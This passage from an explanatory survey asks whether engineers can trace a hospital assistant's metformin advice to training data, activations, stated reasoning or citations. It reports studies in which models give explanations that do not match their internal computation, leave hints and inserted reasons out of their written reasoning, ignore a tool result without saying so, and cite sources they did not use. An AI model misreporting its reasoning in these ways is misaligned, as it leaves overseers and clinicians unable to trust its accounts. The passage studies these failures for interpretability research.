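Actually removing the outdated document moves the guess to 30 and lowers the loss from 28.1 to 0, an effect of −28.1. The estimate has the correct sign, showing that the document hurt the answer, but it is 50% too large because removing one document out of four isn't a small change. With thousands of documents, the estimate would nearly match the actual effect.

Real neural networks also often violate the derivation's assumptions. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction. In neural networks, the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and then *H* may have no usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs for this shift the formula away from the leave-one-out effect it was meant to estimate.

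Some methods follow the whole course of training instead of looking only at the final weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods of this kind assume a simpler training procedure than the one most developers use. They corrected the formula and compared its estimates with reruns in which they left an example out of one training step. On a Llama model with about a billion weights, the correction raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the rerun results from 0.16 to 0.28 when each training step was large, and from 0.33 to 0.67 when the steps were small. The estimates can therefore be fairly good, but their accuracy depends on training settings that users normally don't know.

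### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian is also far too big. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, it has 10,000 trillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this:

- Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and compares the two gradients directly.
- TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced, replaces the Hessian with a table computed from the gradients themselves. The table plays down directions that all the queries share, such as those that come from a template like "is located in the following country".
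- K-FAC replaces the Hessian with a related table that never curves downward, treats each layer separately, and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two tables with a million entries each then do the work of one with a trillion.

They also compressed every gradient and scaled it to length 1, as Chang and colleagues had done. The influence score then becomes a cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, much like the score in an embedding search. It can still rank documents, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

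Searching a full training set still takes a lot of computation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model, so they searched a sample. Chang and colleagues could search everything because they computed each document's compressed gradient once and reused it for every question.

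### Matching words instead

Text matching takes less computation and doesn't use the model's weights. An engineer can run BM25, the word-search formula, over the training text with the assistant's answer as the query. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for exact matches in trillions of training tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data. It then adjusts the ends so that no word is cut in half, and discards any run that is part of a longer one.

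If the assistant had copied a sentence from a drug label, OLMoTrace would find that sentence in the training data, perhaps in hundreds of places. The matches would show where the same words occur, but not which documents changed the weights in a way that led to the advice. If two models trained on the same text produced the same sentence, OLMoTrace would return identical matches for both, even if they had learned the rule from different documents.

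A small change in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code broke long matches into short ones that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A model that paraphrases the metformin rule would cause the same difficulty.

The training texts that cause a model to generate a fact can easily be confused with the texts that express that fact, but they may be different. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an influence method of the same name, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact. However, the benchmark it uses, FTRACE-TREX, gives credit for retrieving texts that express the fact.

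### Training with and without the supporting sentences

Testing whether influence scores lead to the texts that matter requires knowing which texts those are. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models twice to find out. They used small models of the GPT-2 type, a design from 2019, and trained one on part of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text, and another on English Wikipedia. They tested facts that relate two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in a list of options for three different wordings.

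For each fact that a model had learned, they removed every training sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in the fact. If an entity was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it without the other. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Facts with at least 10 supporting sentences | 601 | 3,221 |
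| Accuracy on these facts, full training text | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the full model had learned | 52 | 261 |
| Top-ten sentences that mention both entities, best method | 35% | 26% |

The supporting sentences mattered more than the drops in accuracy, only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, seem to suggest. The full models got only about a fifth of the facts right to begin with, and the drops are net figures. The Common Corpus model lost 52 of the roughly 113 facts it had learned (46%), and the other model lost 261 of about 660 (40%). Because the net drops are smaller than these losses, the filtered models must also have gained about 30 and 160 facts that the full models got wrong.

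Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format. Once "Warsaw" has disappeared from the training text, a model is less likely to choose it over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some gains and losses could also be chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind and shuffled the two training sets independently. More than half of the learned facts survived the filtering. Either the filter missed some sentences, perhaps because they used unusual names, or the models could infer the answer from less direct evidence.

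The attribution test used only the lost facts, because there was some reason to think that the removed sentences had made the difference for them. For each fact, the researchers mixed its supporting sentences into 5 million others and ranked them all by how much more they favoured the right answer than a wrong one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% did for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar was the best method for facts, with K-FAC close behind and gradient similarity last.

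These rates are far above chance. If a fact had 500 supporting sentences among the 5 million, a random pick would be one of them about once in 10,000 tries. But the rates are low for someone who wants to know where an answer came from, and the test was easier than real use. A user normally doesn't have a known right answer to compare with a wrong one, or a guarantee that the supporting sentences are in the sample.

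With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Some of the others had the right relation but the wrong entity, such as Germany in a sentence about a capital. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

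The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results had the same construction, compared with only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". All these figures come from models much smaller than a hospital would use, so they may not hold for larger ones.

### Larger models

Chang and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion weights that they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They checked whether the passages that each method ranked highest stated the fact and whether those passages influenced the model. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on the passage and calculated how much more probable the right answer became.

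BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but worse at finding passages that raised its probability. The extra training step only roughly approximates leave-one-out retraining, because training a finished model a little more isn't the same as removing something it learned early on. Still, the result suggests that the passages that state a fact can differ from those that influence the answer in larger models too. The gap narrowed as models got bigger and trained on more text, so it might be smaller still in current models.

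Ruis and colleagues studied two commercial models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a refined version of K-FAC called EK-FAC. They ranked 5 million documents for each of 40 factual questions. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. This is somewhat at odds with the narrowing gap that Chang and colleagues found, but the two studies are hard to compare. The documents were a small sample of the training data, so the best source was probably missing for some questions, and Ruis and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

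They also ranked documents for 40 simple maths problems. The answers almost never appeared in the top 500, but documents showing how to solve such problems did, for example code for calculating a slope. A document that was influential for one slope problem also tended to be influential for others with different numbers.

The metformin advice combines a fact and a procedure. Some document must have supplied the fact, an eGFR threshold of 30, if the model really learned it. But the model could have learned the procedure, comparing a patient's eGFR with a threshold, from labels for other drugs or from texts unrelated to medicine. Such texts might well appear near the top of a ranking of training documents for the advice.

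### Can a document be a cause without stating the fact?

A defender of influence functions could reply that the low hit rates aren't errors, because the score is supposed to find causes and a passage can help cause an answer without stating the fact. A sentence that mentions only Paris may help a model learn that Paris is a city, that the name is common and that it is a likely answer to questions about capitals. Chang and colleagues looked at the influential passages that did not contain the fact, and many seemed to work this way, by strengthening the model's expectations about names, common entities or types of relation. The facts that survived filtering in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment also fit this view.

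The reply is probably right about some of these documents, but it can't be right about all of them, because fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." score highly at least partly because of the scaling. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also argues that scoring documents against a single query favours texts that resemble it only on the surface. Separating real causes from artefacts would require removing the top-ranked indirect sentences, training again and checking whether the model loses the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that supported a fact by definition, not sentences chosen by their scores, so their results can't show whether the top-ranked indirect sentences are real causes.

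Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX. They removed the documents with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy it lost. Accuracy fell by 30% at the largest number of removals with EK-FAC in its usual form, and by 8% with TRAK. The scores therefore find documents that matter, at least when many are removed together, but this is weaker than showing that a particular document is behind a particular answer.

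Even a perfect list of the training text behind a rule might not help the clinician check it, because the list could be 10,000 sentences that mention metformin, kidneys or thresholds only in passing.

### Why good sources can rank badly

Yu and colleagues also found that part of the problem can be fixed. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. Then they varied one thing at a time. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and EK-FAC's recovery fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but concerned another function reduced TRAK's recovery to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up names were easy to search for.

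This is bad news for the metformin rule, which the training text probably repeats many times among labels for other drugs with similar wording.

They traced the failures to two causes. The usual score averages over every token in a document, while only a few tokens carry the fact. The usual loss also makes those tokens count for less once the model has learned them:

gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

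If the model already gives "30" a probability of 99% when it reads the label, the ordinary gradient is only 1% of the gradient of the token's log-odds. Documents that taught the model a fact it now knows well therefore produce only a small ordinary gradient for that fact. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with plain gradients, this raised the share of sources recovered from 1% to 100%. In the removal test on FTRACE-TREX, the drop in accuracy grew to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes and to 40% for TRAK with the log-odds gradient alone.

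One of their tasks resembles the metformin rule more closely than anything else in this literature. The model learned invented rules that sent an object to one queue or another depending on a single property, much as the metformin advice depends on whether eGFR is below 30. With the usual scoring, no gradient-based method recovered more than 32% of the sources. The changes helped here too, in one case moving a source from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12, but the task remained harder than the others. The experiments covered only one-token answers. The best number of tokens to count also differed between tasks, and choosing it requires known sources, which nobody would have in practice.

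### Which method to believe

When an engineer tries to trace the advice to training documents, the result depends heavily on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Each method used one of four kinds of information, which were gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings and shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information produced rankings with little in common. The study also tested an easier form of agreement, whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between different kinds, it passed 65% only for word matching and embeddings.

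Two methods that share a flaw could agree perfectly, so agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. Schoenegger and Roth also looked only at models after light fine-tuning, with 1,000 documents each. But they worry that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present the one that supports their claim, and that worry would apply to any dispute over training data. Either a developer accused of relying on outdated labels or the accuser could do this.

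Attribution seems more useful when the question is broader. Kowal and colleagues scored training examples by their influence on a general trait instead of on one answer. They fine-tuned models on mixed datasets, including one in which half the examples were bad medical advice. Retraining without the examples that scored highest for "evil" behaviour made the trait much weaker. A hospital that fine-tunes its own assistant could use a similar method to find harmful examples in its data and check the result by retraining, which is feasible at that scale, but it wouldn't learn which document led to the advice for one patient.

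### When the training data are secret

Everything described so far requires having both the model and its training data, but a hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually has neither.

Substitute models can partly make up for a lack of access to the original. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained substitutes on the same data as the original model and computed the attribution scores on them. This worked reasonably well when the substitute belonged to the same family of designs as the original, even if its size was different. It failed when the family was different, and being able to query the original model did not fix this. A hospital, however, could not train a substitute for a large language model on the same data.

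Missing training data is a bigger problem, because there are no documents to score. Zhang, Deng and colleagues leave this case out and point to membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given document was in its training data. If it worked, the hospital could test for the old metformin label and the current one. A positive result would show that a label was in the training data, but not that the advice came from it. They also mention the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary might show that the data included drug labels, but it is unlikely to list which versions.

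The hospital could search public web text for the assistant's wording, but a match wouldn't show that the developer had trained on that page. It could also ask the developer to run the attribution, but would then have to trust the developer's choice of method. If the hospital must be able to trace what a model learned to its source, it would do better to choose one whose training text is open to search, as OLMoTrace requires. Otherwise, it can vary the patient's eGFR to test which threshold the model applies, but it won't find out where the model learned that threshold.

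## Can a model's activations or its own account show what it recalled?

The engineers could look at the model's activations while it produces the metformin advice, instead of searching the training text. Unlike the weights, activations are specific to each answer, so they might show what the model recalled for this patient. A much easier option is to ask the assistant why it advised stopping the drug.

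### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to detect one kind of information. Most probes are linear. For an activation vector *h*, a linear probe computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The engineers might run the model on 2,000 invented patient notes, save the vector at the last token after a middle layer, and label each vector by whether the patient's eGFR was below 30. Training then adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for notes with an eGFR below 30 and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also classifies new notes correctly, the vector contains this information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

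The model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, the patient's eGFR and age, and the later layers used only the eGFR. A probe could read the age perfectly, although the age had no effect on the advice. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and much of what a probe can find there may have no effect on the later layers.

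To test whether a model uses information in its internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method, activation patching, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Researchers run the model on two inputs and replace one component's output in the first run with its output from the second. In causal tracing, a version of this method, one input is a noisy copy of the other. The engineers could take the vector from a note with an eGFR of 80 and insert it into the run for the patient whose eGFR is 28. If the model then advises continuing metformin, something in that vector affects its advice.

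The patch replaces the whole vector, so a narrower test would change only the part that lies along the probe's direction *w*. Ablation also tests whether the model uses a component, but it suppresses the component instead of replacing it. Yona and colleagues used ablation to show that some neurons matter for recalling facts about a single person.

### Splitting a state into features

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which Xetrieval used to explain matches between embeddings, need no labels. Applied to an activation *h*, they rebuild it from a few feature directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ:

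*ĥ* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

In a common version, training minimizes

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The developers choose λ and the number of features in the dictionary, and both choices affect which features they find.

Suppose a text about metformin in kidney disease produces the activation (1, 1). A small dictionary has the direction (1, 0) for metformin and (0, 1) for kidney disease. With λ = 0.2, the best strengths are 0.9 each, for a total loss of 0.38. A larger dictionary might also have the direction (0.71, 0.71). Using this direction alone, with a strength of 1.31, gives a loss of only 0.27, so training favours it. An engineer using the small dictionary would report two concepts, metformin and kidney disease, while an engineer using the larger one would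 report a single concept, metformin in kidney disease, for the same activation.

Neither reconstruction is exact, because the penalty pulls every strength a little below the value that fits best. A real autoencoder also leaves out whatever its dictionary has no room for. A rule about one drug could easily be left out, and then the list of active features would contain no sign that the model had recalled it.

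Training also leaves the features unnamed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards reconstruction, and that features nobody could interpret would score just as well. People or other models have to name the features afterwards, as in Xetrieval, and the usual test of a name is whether it predicts when the feature will be active on other text. A feature that responds to the style of drug labels could pass this test under the name "kidney disease" if most of the test passages about kidneys came from drug labels.

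Experts' descriptions of other components can have the same weakness. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a part of a small model's attention that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. Across 150 texts, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others in producing one answer, from the words in the input to the word in the output. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a set of these graphs in 2025. In the example that Šekrst and Geld retell, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The model therefore seemed to recall first that Dallas is in Texas and then that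 the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph was only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This comes close to what the clinician wants, because it identifies an intermediate fact and shows that the answer depended on it. A similar graph for the metformin advice might run from "28" through something like "severe kidney impairment" to "stopped". It would not show where the model learned this.

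The engineers might not get such a graph. The Anthropic researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. Each graph also took a lot of human work.

The graph also describes the model only indirectly, because the researchers drew it from a replacement. They trained this replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate parts of the model using features that people can interpret. Šekrst and Geld stress that such an explanation holds for the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. The Sacramento test offers some support for the explanation because the changed answer came from the original model, but the feature that the researchers manipulated belonged to the replacement.

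### Words that the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read intermediate facts in a different way. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words for each activation, namely the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. It works in three steps:

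1. For a given layer, calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones.
2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 different texts. This gives one table of numbers, *J*, for the layer.
3. Multiply an activation by *J*, then apply the model's usual last step to get token probabilities. The top tokens are the readout.

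The averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one sentence. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the last step directly to the intermediate activation. It gives similar results in the last few layers but works poorly in early ones.

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer that matched the swap ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

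They also found a clear case of information that is readable but unused. When they gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task was. They then swapped this representation of "Spanish" for one of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. It must have relied on some other representation of the language for these two tasks.

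Simple factual recall may also mostly bypass these words. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. They count one-step recall among the things the model does automatically. But the score on TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge, dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku model. TriviaQA doesn't provide answer options, so the model may need these directions to produce a fact but not to recognize one.

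For the metformin advice, the lens might well show "kidney" as the model reads the patient's note, but it would be less useful for checking the threshold. The basic lens covers only single-token concepts, and attempts to swap one number word for another often failed. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens misreads them, and the experiments do not show which. So an engineer who found no "30" in the readout could not conclude that the model had ignored the threshold.

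### Turning a state into sentences

A list of words still needs interpretation, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the input of another, along with the layer number and a plain-language question about the activations. It trains the second model on tasks with known answers, such as predicting which tokens came before or after the activation or answering questions about the instructions in the original input, but nobody has such answers for what a model was recalling.

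Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to explain. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from that text alone. They train both to make the reconstruction *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible, and they report the result as

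fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean activation|²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement over always guessing the mean. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of their cases, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs supported this by showing that the model attended to both numbers but more strongly to its own. A hospital assistant could likewise ignore the retrieved guideline that the clinician asked about.

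The descriptions needed this outside support because good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can do that without describing the activation truthfully. The barcode on a box of tablets likewise identifies the drug without describing its effects.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports their point. Training normally starts from summaries written by Claude, and the experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one with ordinary summaries and one with summaries that they had told Claude to make false. By the end, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well:

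| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A description is "plausible" here if another language model judges it true of the text the model was reading. Even the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions became less plausible as its reconstruction improved, probably because they usually end by quoting the last token, and that quotation contributes most to the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on such endings still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67.

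The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. Its claims are plausible 64% of the time when they concern a text's theme, 28% when they name something specific and 24% when they give details. But it reconstructs activations less accurately than the small model's autoencoder, scoring 0.61, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to truth when comparing autoencoders too.

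Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them with other methods. They found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. In one test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the model's planned rhyme, then altered the model's activation using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

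If the verbalizer described the metformin activation as "a drug that is unsafe with poor kidney function", the engineers would have a hypothesis to test. If it added "according to the 2016 label", they should probably disregard the date. All the accuracy figures are for claims about the input text, which someone can check by reading it, and there are no comparable figures for claims about what the model recalled.

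### Facts that a model never states

A model's answers can also leave out facts that its activations contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on facts that are hard to guess, such as the name of someone's spouse or the company that makes a certain product. For each question, they collected 1,000 sampled answers and one generated by always choosing the most likely token. If the correct answer from their dataset was missing, they added it. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong.

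They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks these answers:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

This depends on how one scores an answer. The external scores use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions.

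Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, and its answers show the difference. The B58 is a bus, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, so matching each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| Score | Pairs in the right order, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 |
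| Probability of "True" | 5 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 |

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of fact. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

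The information very probably comes from the model rather than the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data and a linear probe can store little factual information. But this result, too, shows only what someone can decode. The model may be unable to use the information when it writes an answer, so the word "knowledge" makes the finding sound stronger than it is.

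Questioning a model does not reveal everything it contains. If the hospital asked its assistant a thousand times for the eGFR limit for metformin and always got the old limit, the weights could still hold the current one. Asking the model to judge a suggested answer reveals more than asking an open question, since the "True" score was the best external score throughout, but someone has to think of the right answer to suggest.

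### Asking the model why

If the clinician asks the assistant for its reasons, it will probably write that the patient's eGFR is below 30 and that metformin carries a risk of lactic acidosis. The model generates this explanation one token at a time, like any other text. It could have learned the explanation from textbooks on why doctors stop metformin, so the explanation may not reflect what happened in the model's layers when it gave the advice.

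The Anthropic paper with the Dallas graph describes a case of this in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. That method works, but the graph for this sum showed the model using a different one. A medical explanation could likewise be correct without describing how the model reached its advice.

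Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give a better view of the process. Researchers test this reasoning with hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again, with a hint in the input that points to a particular answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

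The disclosure rate is the share of the switched answers whose reasoning includes the hint as a factor. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They found rates as low as 25%, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The overall rate was much higher, but it depended on the grading method. It was 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% when the same reasoning was graded by an automatic process based partly on matching text patterns. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion. The paper concludes that models disclose social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules, but the size of that difference is uncertain because the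 grading methods differed most on social pressure.

The paper also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer that users see. For example, if a patient's note says that a senior colleague would prefer to stop metformin, the model's reasoning might mention the colleague while its answer mentions only the eGFR. The finding is only a rough indication because the comparison relied on keywords.

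*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenters inserted sentences into the models' reasoning, such as one saying to avoid Lincoln, and later asked the models to explain their answers. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned the inserted reason when it was extreme. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible reasons considerably more often, disclosed only 17.9% of the extreme ones.

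### When the reasoning has to be on the page

The insertion test also counts in favour of written reasoning. The answers changed when the reasoning did, so the models were using it. Their later explanations were less reliable.

Written reasoning should be most informative when a model can't solve the task without it. A model can follow a hint in one step without needing to write this down, but a long calculation has intermediate results that must be kept somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing the strongest lens directions hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think the written steps stored information that the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

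This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that each written step is accurate. Models can also write more reasoning than they need to reach an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites an experiment in which probes on a model's activations indicated that it had reached its answer early and then continued reasoning.

Comparing 28 with 30 is easy enough that a large model can probably do it without writing anything. A sentence such as "The eGFR is 28, which is below 30" is therefore weak evidence of how the model decided. If the dose of another drug depended on the patient's weight, age and three lab values, the written calculation would probably be stronger evidence.

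The engineers could edit the written threshold to check whether the model relies on it. For a patient with an eGFR of 50, they could change the reasoning from "metformin is unsuitable below 30" to "metformin is unsuitable below 60" and let the model finish its answer. If it then advises stopping the drug, it was following the text. If it still advises continuing the drug, it was probably using something else, such as the threshold in its weights.

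### What the hospital can do without the weights

Probes, patching, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all require access to a model's activations. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has this access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for several such models, but the hospital would still need specialists to use them. A hospital that uses a commercial model through an interface sees only text and perhaps token probabilities. It would need the developer to examine the activations, just as it would need the developer to trace the training data.

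The same applies to a court that wants to examine advice from last year. Even the developer could not recompute the activations unless someone had kept the exact input, including any retrieved records, and the version of the model that gave the advice.

The hospital can vary the patient's eGFR as before. If the interface returns token probabilities, the hospital can also calculate the "True" score for several possible thresholds. It can edit the written reasoning only if the interface lets users supply part of the model's reply, and some interfaces hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

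The hint experiment needs only the ability to send text to the assistant. Staff could take invented patients for whom the assistant recommends continuing metformin, add a line saying that a consultant would rather stop it, and record how often the advice changes. They could then count how many of the changed answers mention the consultant in their explanations. If most cite only kidney function, the clinicians would know not to treat the assistant's stated reasons as a record of what affected its advice.

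## Does a cited source show what the answer relied on?

Many assistants attach citations to their answers. The hospital's assistant might advise stopping metformin and add a link to the current drug label. The link looks more useful to the clinician than the model's own account of its reasons, because she can read the label herself.

She can read the source to confirm that it exists and supports the advice, but this doesn't show that the model used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish between support and use in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the model's input and causally affected the statement.

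### How a model can cite a label it did not use

Suppose the weights already hold the rule about metformin and the search has placed the current label in the input. The model could then produce its advice as follows:

1. It gives "stopped" a high probability because of the weights, and would do so without the label.
2. It then has to add a source. The label contains "metformin", "eGFR" and "30", so the label's number in the list of sources becomes the most probable next token.

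The result is identical to what the model would write if it had taken the threshold from the label. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for a supporting document. Systems that write the answer and citations together may cite the sources they relied on, but nothing guarantees that they do.

If the label supports the advice and applies to this patient, the advice is largely justified in this case, however the model arrived at it. But knowing what the model relied on helps predict what it will do when the guidance changes. An assistant that relied on the label and one that relied on its weights would both cite the same page today. If the label's threshold changed tomorrow, the first would change its advice, while the second might not.

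### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. A phrase on its own isn't evidence for an answer, so if the model cited the altered document, they treated that as a sign that it was matching words.

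The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The 55% figure is doubtful because the model may well cite a document again once it has cited it, whatever words are added. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and also checked what the model did without the added words. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the unaltered version 100% of the time and the altered version 79% to 90% of the time, so the high rate for altered documents does not show that the added words caused the citations.

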